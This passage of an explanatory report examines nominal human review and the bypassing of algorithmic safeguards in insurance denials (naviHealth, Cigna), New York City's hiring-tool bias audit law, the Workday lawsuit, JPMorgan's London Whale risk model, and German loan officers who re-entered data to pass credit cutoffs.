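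At the April meeting the committee also approved a second tool, which pointed clinicians to relevant evidence in a patient's records and cut six to ten minutes from each review. When members asked about bias, they were told that the clinician was responsible for verifying the evidence. The company relied on human review to catch the tool's errors while counting shorter reviews as a benefit.

Neither tool was nH Predict, and neither could issue a denial. The Subcommittee says the minutes indicate that clinicians who used the first tool denied more requests, not that the tool made the decisions for them.

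UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care was nearly the same in 2022 (7.6%) as in 2019 (7.3%). The steepest rise was for requests for care in skilled nursing facilities, from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare.

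### The 2026 figures

Newer data suggest that the refusal rate for nursing facilities stayed high. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on requests that 19 insurers had processed in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) found that the insurers together refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. NaviHealth handled half of these requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.

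The gap was much wider for people who already lived in nursing homes. Insurers and contractors refused 40% of their requests for skilled care, against 11% for everyone else. Ross and Herman had reported that naviHealth's frontline staff could not approve most such requests and had to pass them to doctors, who, according to employees, usually refused them. NaviHealth disputed this, saying that the cases were complex and needed a doctor's expertise. It dropped the restriction in November 2023, seven months before the period that HHS OIG examined. While the restriction applied, passing a case to a doctor ruled out a quick approval, so the additional human review did not necessarily give patients more protection.

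In July, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Their letter, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), says the company's denial rate for nursing facilities was 12.9% in June 2024, up from 12.6% in 2022. It also cites the inspector general's finding that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of these denials when patients appealed them.

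### What reversals on appeal can show

Appeals reveal little about the denials that nobody appealed, so the 99.7% figure should not be read as an error rate. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth nonetheless allege that the company knows nH Predict has a "90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). In a parallel suit against Humana, the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) infers that the tool is inaccurate from the claim that over 90% of denials are reversed.

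Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 98. If every reversal corrects a mistake, at least 98 denials were wrong. Nobody has re-examined the other 900. If all of those were right, the error rate is 9.8%. If all were wrong, it is 99.8%. In general,

share of denials that were wrong = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*,

where *a* is the share appealed, *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The first two are known, but *u* could be anything from 0 to 1.

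The same calculation works for the inspector general's figures, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column assumes that every appeal decision was correct.

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13–77% |
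| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13–82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17–99% |

Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the share of all denials that were wrong lower than the success rate of appeals suggests. But some of the sickest patients have strong cases and lack the energy to appeal, especially if they have dementia and no family nearby.

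Even the lower ends of these ranges could be too high. According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, an appeal the insurer rejects goes to an independent reviewer, and the plan's public quality rating suffers if that reviewer overturns the denial. When few people appeal, an insurer may find it cheaper to pay the claim than to defend the denial. The insurers' association AHIP told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from faulty paperwork, which a hospital can correct on appeal. In those cases the first reviewer may have been right given the information available.

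Experts can estimate errors more directly by checking the files for a random sample of denials. The inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The sample covered several insurers and all kinds of care, so it does not give an error rate for naviHealth, especially since the inspector general singled out care after a hospital stay as a common source of wrongful denials. The audit still shows how far the error rate in a random sample can differ from the success rate on appeal.

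The 99.7% reversal rate is still damaging, whatever UnitedHealthcare's reasons for giving in, because its denials of nursing-facility care held almost exclusively for people who did not challenge them. Patients denied at the first review had to appeal to get care, and those who did often waited in a hospital bed. KFF reports that a denial delayed care by five to six days on average across the insurers.

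Appeal figures could become even less informative if insurers learned to predict who would appeal. A UnitedHealthcare working group discussed making such predictions in December 2022 and January 2023. Its stated aim was to make the correct decision early and avoid appeals. That would be welcome if it meant fewer wrong denials for everyone. But if the company corrected only the cases it expected people to contest, appeals would fall while other patients were no better off. The Subcommittee's documents show that staff explored the idea, but do not show that they put it into use.

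### The lawsuit and the missing evidence

The families of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth in 2023. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarises their central allegation that the company used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the members' insurance agreements. An earlier ruling found that Medicare law displaced several of the families' state-law claims, but it let the contract claims continue (summarised in Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025)). The case therefore depends largely on whether UnitedHealth kept its promises about who would make coverage decisions and how.

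The order, issued on 9 March, could produce evidence that the public record lacks. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge granted, at least in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests. UnitedHealth must hand over its analyses of nH Predict, records of its internal AI review board, and the names of staff involved in denials for 300 members. It must also produce performance evaluations and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors. These matter most for judging whether the human review was nominal, because they could show whether the doctors, too, had a reason to follow the prediction. The judge refused access to the source code, which would show how the tool predicts the length of a stay but not how managers used the result.

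Hilton reports in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that UnitedHealth obtained an extension to 29 April for the documents. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that by August the two sides were arguing over a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add after the deadline. None of these rulings decides whether the algorithm led to wrongful denials. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, told Becker’s that such allegations are false, that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, and that nH Predict only helps guide recovery planning.

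The rise in denials is not conclusive evidence either. Becker's reports that nH Predict was deployed in July 2019, but the largest increases came in 2021 and 2022, when naviHealth was taking over UnitedHealthcare's admission requests. That timing fits a change in management at least as well as the introduction of an algorithm. The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because regulators temporarily relaxed some admission rules. CVS began using AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities in April 2021, yet its denial rate for post-hospital care remained fairly stable, so technology of this kind does not raise denial rates by itself.

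The two sides also disagree about whether nH Predict affected admissions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 said a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the Subcommittee the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions. One current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. If the company is right, neither the 22.7% nor the 99.7% measures the effect of nH Predict, because both figures concern admissions. The 1% target concerned the length of stays.

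Blumenthal and Hawley asked for the missing figures on stays: how many notices UnitedHealthcare sends to end coverage, how long patients have been in the facility when they receive one, and how many patients who win an appeal soon receive another notice. A former case manager told Ross and Herman that a new denial nearly always followed a successful appeal. NaviHealth says repeat denials have legitimate causes, such as the completion of a wheelchair ramp that a patient needed before returning home.

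### Batch denials at Cigna

In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica reported that another insurer, Cigna, used a cruder form of nominal review. Its PxDx system compared each claim's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors could then reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting and said the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for routine, low-cost services that patients had already received.

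Nobody can assess a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds, so the timing alone is strong evidence that Cigna's doctors reviewed claims in name only. NaviHealth's process involved much more human work, as case managers gathered records and spoke to patients and their families. The alleged problem there was the targets the case managers had to meet, which are harder to detect from a log of how long a doctor kept a file open.

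## Hiring: New York City's bias audit law

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software but largely leaves each employer to judge whether the requirement applies to its own software. This gives employers more freedom than UnitedHealth had, since UnitedHealth accepted that doctors had to sign its denials.

The safeguard is a yearly bias audit. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, describe the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring systems. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if it meets three conditions:

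1. An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
2. The employer has published a summary of the results on its website.
3. The employer has told candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. A full year of daily use at the top rate would cost $547,500.

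Auditors compare men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations such as Asian women and white men. They don't have to look at age or disability. They use a measure called the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule".

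Local Law 144 sets no passing score. The city's rules include a sample audit of an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might violate other discrimination laws. The city was relying on publicity, because applicants could avoid employers with bad results, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer tools.

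### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer:

- relies on its score, ranking or recommendation alone,
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two retailers lease the same software for scoring CVs. The first gives the score a weight of 50%, and a writing test and years of experience 25% each. It needs a bias audit because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. The second gives all three the same weight, so it doesn't need an audit, even though the software would give an applicant the same score at both retailers.

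The second retailer may also not follow its stated weights in practice. If a recruiter sees 400 applicants sorted by score and opens only the first 40 files, the recruiter has rejected the other 360 on score alone, without considering the other two criteria. The score then outweighs everything else, but the retailer's written policy does not show this. This is exclusion from scope, even if the retailer sincerely believes that its tool is exempt.

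Employers complain, with some reason, that the definition is hard to apply. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls the question of coverage "highly fact-specific" and advises companies to work through it with lawyers. Wright and colleagues found employers who seemed confused about whether the law covered them. Some told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough for an exemption. One published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool fell outside the law.

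A simpler test, such as whether the software scores or ranks applicants at all, would be easier to follow and check, but it would also make many more employers pay for audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry influenced the present wording, so employers' complaints about it deserve a little less sympathy.

### Null compliance

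In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the findings and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

Outsiders can't tell whether the 95% of employers with no published audit broke the law, because they can't tell whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Missing notices may not be violations either, since employers can send them by email.

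Nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so the compliance rate is unknown. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had published an audit. The compliance rate would be 70% if 20 of the 267 used covered tools, and 7% if 200 did.

The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply. This is a lawful way to avoid an audit and may be what some supporters of the law wanted. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

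Some employers probably hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

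Withholding an audit can cost less than publishing it. A published ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than $547,500. The risk of federal enforcement has shrunk since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the disparate impact theory, the idea behind the "effects test" in lending (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). Private plaintiffs can still use the theory.

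### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues ran the largest study of the audits themselves. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published any. More than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, but that figure includes a lot of software the law doesn't cover, so the gap is another case of null compliance.

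In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted only nine such ratios in 386. The two figures differ partly because the first counts whole audits, and an audit with twenty ratios is included even if only one is low. Small groups also produce low ratios by chance. In one of the city's sample audits, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

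Missing data are a more serious problem. Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and in several audits they far outnumbered the rest. In the earlier example, suppose the tool also assessed 50 people whose sex wasn't recorded, all of them women. The selection rate for men in the table would still be 50%.

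| The 50 unrecorded applicants | Women selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, 10 selected | 50 of 150 | 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, none selected | 40 of 150 | 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, all selected | 90 of 150 | 60% | 1.20 |

An audit that reports 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from 0.53 to 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the real audits. If *n* is the number of recorded applicants in a group, *s* the number of them selected, and *x* the number of applicants with missing data, then the group's true selection rate lies between

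*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. For 70% of the ratios the researchers could check, the lower end was below 0.8. The lower end deliberately assumes an extreme case, since the unrecorded applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share below 0.8 fell to 28%. The law requires auditors to report how many applicants they left out, but not how many of those the tool selected. That second number would help to show whether the tool treated these applicants differently.

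Even complete data may come mostly from other employers. The city lets an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, provided the employer contributed its own or has never used the tool. Pooling is reasonable because a company that hires a dozen people a year has too few applicants for a meaningful ratio. But other employers' good results can hide one employer's bad ones, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analysis.

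Auditors may use test data when there isn't enough real data, and about 16% of the reports did so. At least one of these audits used scores from a random number generator, which will produce nearly equal results for every large group, however the tool scores real applicants.

### How outcomes change after an audit

For tools that give applicants a score, the auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median. Few employers use the median as their cutoff. A company with 200 applicants and one vacancy might interview the top 20, and the impact ratio at that cutoff can be quite different.

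Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the men's scores are more spread out, with more very high and very low ones. These invented figures show what could happen:

| Applicants the employer advances | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (above the median) | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Top 50 | 29 | 21 | 0.72 |
| Top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The audit would accurately report a perfect 1.00. The employer could then raise its cut-off from the top 50 to the top 20 without changing the software or needing a new audit. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made a similar criticism in *Local Law 144* before the law took effect. They argued that the median measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores, and they gave theoretical examples in which it seemed to underestimate the bias. They work for Holistic AI, a company that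 sells audits using the measure they criticised.

Filters can have the same effect before the tool scores anyone. Suppose a recruiter excludes applicants with an employment gap of more than a year, which removes 10 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women. The tool then selects half of the men and half of the women who remain, or 45 men and 35 women. An audit of the tool alone gives an impact ratio of 1.0, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.35 ÷ 0.45, or 0.78. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city never specified whether an audit should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process.

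The order in which recruiters read applications matters too. If they start with the highest score and stop when they have five good candidates, the last application they read becomes the cut-off. It might be the 15th in a busy week and the 60th in a quiet one, and no policy or settings page will show it.

Employers can do all of this without wanting to evade the law. A recruiter usually raises a cut-off because there are too many applicants. Gerchick and colleagues say that employers commonly set different thresholds for the same tool, but the published audits can't show how much this changes the results at a particular company, because pooling the data hides each employer's threshold.

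### Enforcement by the city

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing whether software was involved or how much it influenced the decision.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the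 results. The department had also made little use of the technical experts available in another city office.

These are potential violations, and nobody has published a ruling on them. The 32 companies are also an odd group to check for compliance, because researchers had already found that they published audits. Neither figure covers the employers most likely to be breaking the law, which are those that published nothing.

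The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

In its reply, the department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department depends on complaints and was not receiving most of them. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, who report these refusals, work for DCI Consulting,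 which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. Even so, the refusals leave the main gap in enforcement, which is that an employer that wrongly decides its tool is exempt has little reason to expect an investigation.

Enforcement still seemed slow in the summer of 2026. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warned employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that "quiet enforcement activity should not be read as low exposure". They said a tougher approach might follow if the department carries out the recommendations. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

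### Cost and access to data

Employers that comply with the law have the most reason to complain about it. A company that accepts that the law covers its tool must pay an auditor every year, publish figures that could help someone sue it, and update its notices. A competitor that uses the same tool but decides it is exempt does none of this. No federal body has promised that the published audits won't count against the employer.

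Employers are also responsible for software they did not build. Most lease their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that usually neither the employer nor its auditor can access the vendor's systems and training data. New York City put the duty on employers partly because it has no power over developers based elsewhere. Employers aren't entirely to blame for the missing demographic data, since applicants can decline to provide them.

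Some auditors share these concerns. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems they had while building software to help employers comply, including the law's data requirements, its demographic categories and the reliability of the data. They run an auditing company, Eticas, and propose better-designed audits. Employers who want lower costs and auditors who want more thorough tests agree that the current rules are unclear, but they would probably change them in opposite ways.

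### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may do more than Local Law 144 to hold vendors responsible for their tools. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four people over 40 later joined him. According to a 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview. A New York bias audit would not have tested the age claim, which is now the largest part of the case.

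Workday argues that its customers do the hiring. It told Reuters that its tools look only at job qualifications, go through rigorous tests, and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else" (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday's tools their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them on to an interview (Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*). An employer can't escape liability by delegating that job, and the agent who takes it on can be liable too (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*).

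It is harder to tell whether the vendor's model or the employer's settings caused a rejection. Workday argued that the age claims didn't belong in one collective case because its tools could affect applicants differently from one employer to the next. Lin rejected that argument in May 2025 and gave the collective preliminary approval, treating the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen people as a single policy (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). If Workday is right that the effects differ between employers, that would help it in court, but it would also be a good reason to distrust bias audits that pool many employers' data.

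Workday has since lost most of its attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She also dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim, because the complaint didn't explain how the software could have detected that person's cancer and asthma (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In June, after the plaintiffs amended their complaint, she let them argue that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. She also let people who live outside California bring claims under its law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. In July she refused to let Workday appeal her age discrimination ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

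All of these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Workday can still ask the court to break up the collective. The evidence is still incomplete, partly because of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Workday gave them a list of its customers in October 2025, but seven months later they had not demanded documents from any of those companies, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They were also still waiting for Workday's bias audits. The customers' records may matter just as much, because they could show which features each employer switched on and what its recruiters did with the results.

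## Finance: model validation at JPMorgan and credit scoring by loan officers

The Workday plaintiffs still lack records of how customers used the software. Two older banking cases have unusually detailed records of how staff bypassed safeguards, though the statistical models involved predate today's AI. At JPMorgan Chase, investigators read the emails in which staff discussed replacing a risk model. At a German bank, researchers had data on loan officers' repeated attempts to get applicants past a credit score. A more recent case, a 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest, concerns an AI model that the company allegedly never tested for bias.

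### Value at risk

In 2012, JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invests deposits that the bank has not lent out, made the trades. One of the office's traders, Bruno Iksil, took positions so large that other traders called him the "London Whale". JPMorgan's management task force published its account of the losses in January 2013, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a 300-page report that March.

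The bank limited the CIO's trading partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on a given share of days. JPMorgan set that share at 95%, so a VaR of $95 million means that the bank expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, but it does not measure how much more.

In its simplest form,

VaR = 1.645 × *σ* × *V*,

where *V* is the value of the portfolio and *σ* is its volatility, the standard deviation of its daily percentage changes. The number 1.645 marks off the worst 5% of days if those changes follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. JPMorgan's models were more complicated, but the formula shows why the volatility estimate matters so much. These figures are invented, apart from the limit:

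| Estimated daily volatility | VaR of a $10 billion portfolio | Largest portfolio allowed by a $95 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | $82 million | $11.6 billion |
| 0.25% | $41 million | $23.1 billion |

Halving the volatility estimate doubles the position traders can hold without asking for a higher limit. If the true volatility is still 0.50%, the larger portfolio has a VaR of $190 million, twice the limit.

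### A breached limit and a replacement model

The CIO's actual VaR limit was $95 million. According to the two reports, events in 2012 unfolded as follows:

1. In mid-January, the CIO exceeded its own limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row.
2. Staff asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer to raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month. They added that a new CIO model, still under review, would reduce the unit's VaR by 44%. Both executives agreed to the increase.
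3. On 30 January, the bank's Model Review Group, which validated models, approved the replacement. The CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach was over.
4. The traders kept buying. Their credit portfolio had a face value of $51 billion at the start of the year and $157 billion by the end of March. The head of the CIO, Ina Drew, ordered them to stop on 23 March.
5. On 13 April, the bank reported that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. Dimon called the press coverage a "tempest in a teapot". By then the portfolio had lost more than $1 billion.
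6. On 10 May, the bank withdrew the new model, went back to the old one and corrected the average to $129 million.

This is retuning, since the limit stayed the same while a new model made the CIO much less likely to reach it. The bank had respectable reasons for replacing the old model. CIO staff thought it overstated risk and had begun work on a successor in 2011, before the breach. International capital rules were also changing. If the new model had been more accurate, the bank would have been right to adopt it, even though it also helped the traders.

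The bank's approval of the model is harder to defend. A CIO trader had commissioned the model from a quantitative analyst in the same unit who had never built a VaR model before. After the breach, CIO staff pressed the Model Review Group to finish its review quickly. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers sped up as a result, and thought they may have been more willing to overlook problems.

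The validators, who were independent of the traders, had noticed at least one serious problem. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The validators recognised that this invited mistakes but approved the model after the CIO promised to automate the process, which it never did. They also required only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual gains and losses.

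Forensic Legibility, an online collection of case studies, recommends extra scrutiny whenever the people who hold a position propose changing the model that measures its risk. Under that rule, the approaching deadline would have been a reason to slow down.

### Dividing by the sum

After the losses, the bank found an error in the spreadsheets. The model estimated volatility from the relative change in certain rates. The analyst had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

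Suppose a rate falls from 4 to 2, a change of 2. The average of the two rates is 3, so the relative change should be 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The spreadsheet would instead divide by their sum and give 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the result is half what it should be for any pair of rates.

The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility estimates and lowered VaR, but could not determine by how much, partly because it didn't know whether the error affected every instrument in the portfolio. The new method was also supposed to produce lower figures even without mistakes, so the error may not explain the entire drop from $132 million to $66 million. Forensic Legibility says it is disputed whether someone introduced the error deliberately, but an accident is easy to believe because the process relied on copying and pasting.

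The error was a technical defect, not a bypass. The validators might have found it with more time. Recalculating one result by hand would have revealed it, and a 50% fall in measured risk while the portfolio was growing was a good reason to check.

PFI's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*, a commentary on the task force's report, identifies a problem that correct arithmetic would not have solved. The CIO's models assumed that credit derivatives follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme losses look far too unlikely. Drew described one day's loss as an "eight standard deviation" event, which should happen once in several trillion years under a normal distribution.

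### The other warnings

The new model was only part of the reason the traders could continue. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. By mid-April, the traders had exceeded a limit on the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in credit prices by more than 1,000%. The bank could have acted on these breaches regardless of the VaR model's results.

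In February, a calculation designed for capital rules estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, which was close to the eventual loss. A senior CIO risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate's accuracy may have been partly luck, but the manager should still have found out what produced it instead of dismissing it.

These other breaches make it doubtful that keeping the old VaR model would have prevented most of the loss. The old model would have kept the CIO above a limit that Dimon personally watched, and senior management would have had to approve any further exception. But those managers had already granted one increase within days.

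In its July 2012 slides, *CIO Task Force Update*, JPMorgan Chase called the Chief Investment Office's (CIO's) judgement, execution and escalation of problems "poor" and admitted that scrutiny had not kept up with changes in the portfolio. According to *Forensic Legibility*, other market participants and journalists noticed the unusual positions before the bank's own risk controls exposed the problem, and regulators later fined the bank more than $1 billion.

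### Loan officers who tried again

JPMorgan's traders needed the validators' approval to change their model. A loan officer can get a similar result by changing the data that goes into the model instead.

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied nearly 250,000 retail loan applications at a German bank. The bank paid its loan officers based on how much they lent. To stop them from approving friends or bad risks, it took away their discretion. Officers entered "hard" information, such as income and existing debts, and software turned it into a rating. The bank rejected applicants rated below a cut-off.

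But the officer could enter the data again. Suppose an applicant earns €2,000 a month, plus overtime in some months. The officer enters €2,000, and the rating falls just short. On the second attempt, the officer enters €2,200 to include the overtime, and the applicant passes. Even hard information such as income leaves room for judgement, and it would be expensive for the bank to check every figure.

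Some second attempts are innocent corrections, made because an officer mistyped a number or an applicant remembered a savings account halfway through the interview. Simply counting repeated entries would mix these corrections with manipulation, so in an earlier version of the paper, Berg, Puri and Rocholl used two tests to separate them.

One test used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below a cut-off with cases just above it. In a hypothetical example with a cut-off of 60 points, applicants who first score 59 and 61 are nearly identical, so officers should make about as many typing mistakes with both groups. If officers re-enter the data for 30% of the applicants at 59 but only 5% of those at 61, typing mistakes can't explain the gap. In the bank's data, officers made more attempts when an application failed the cut-off.

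The other test used a change in the cut-off. If the bank raised it from 60 to 65 points, for example, an applicant with 62 would no longer pass without the officer's help, even though nothing about the applicant had changed. The pattern of officers' repeated scoring attempts changed when the bank moved the cut-off, which is hard to explain unless they were aiming for it.

The researchers also found that, among loans with the same final rating, those that had needed more attempts were more likely to default. If the officers had been making honest corrections, these loans should have performed as well as the others. On average, then, the officers were apparently not rescuing good borrowers whom the software had misjudged. Berg and colleagues found manipulation across many loan officers, so the bank could not have solved the problem by firing a few of them.

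This practice is closest to retuning, but the officer adjusts the applicant's data instead of the safeguard. Nobody overrules the rating, moves the threshold or alters the model, so the practice doesn't fully match any of the five kinds of bypass.

Repeated attempts can also mislead the people who validate the model. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have a final estimated default risk of 5%. The 800 who passed on the first attempt do have a risk of 5%, but the other 200 needed several attempts and have a true risk of 8%.

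| Borrowers | Defaults the model predicts | Defaults that occur |
|---|---|---|
| 800 who passed on the first attempt | 40 | 40 |
| 200 who needed several attempts | 10 | 16 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 56 |

A validator who sees only the totals finds 56 defaults instead of 50, which could easily be chance. If the bank later recalibrates the model to match, it will raise the estimated risk of the 800 honest cases too, and some future applicants will lose loans because of other people's false data. A validator who can see every attempt is much more likely to find the false data.

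All the officers in the study had an incentive to lend more, so the study alone cannot show how they would have behaved on a fixed salary. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a controlled experiment at another lender that compared fixed salaries with volume-based pay. In the experiment, volume-based pay raised lending by 31% and default rates by 28%.

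### Earnest's student loans

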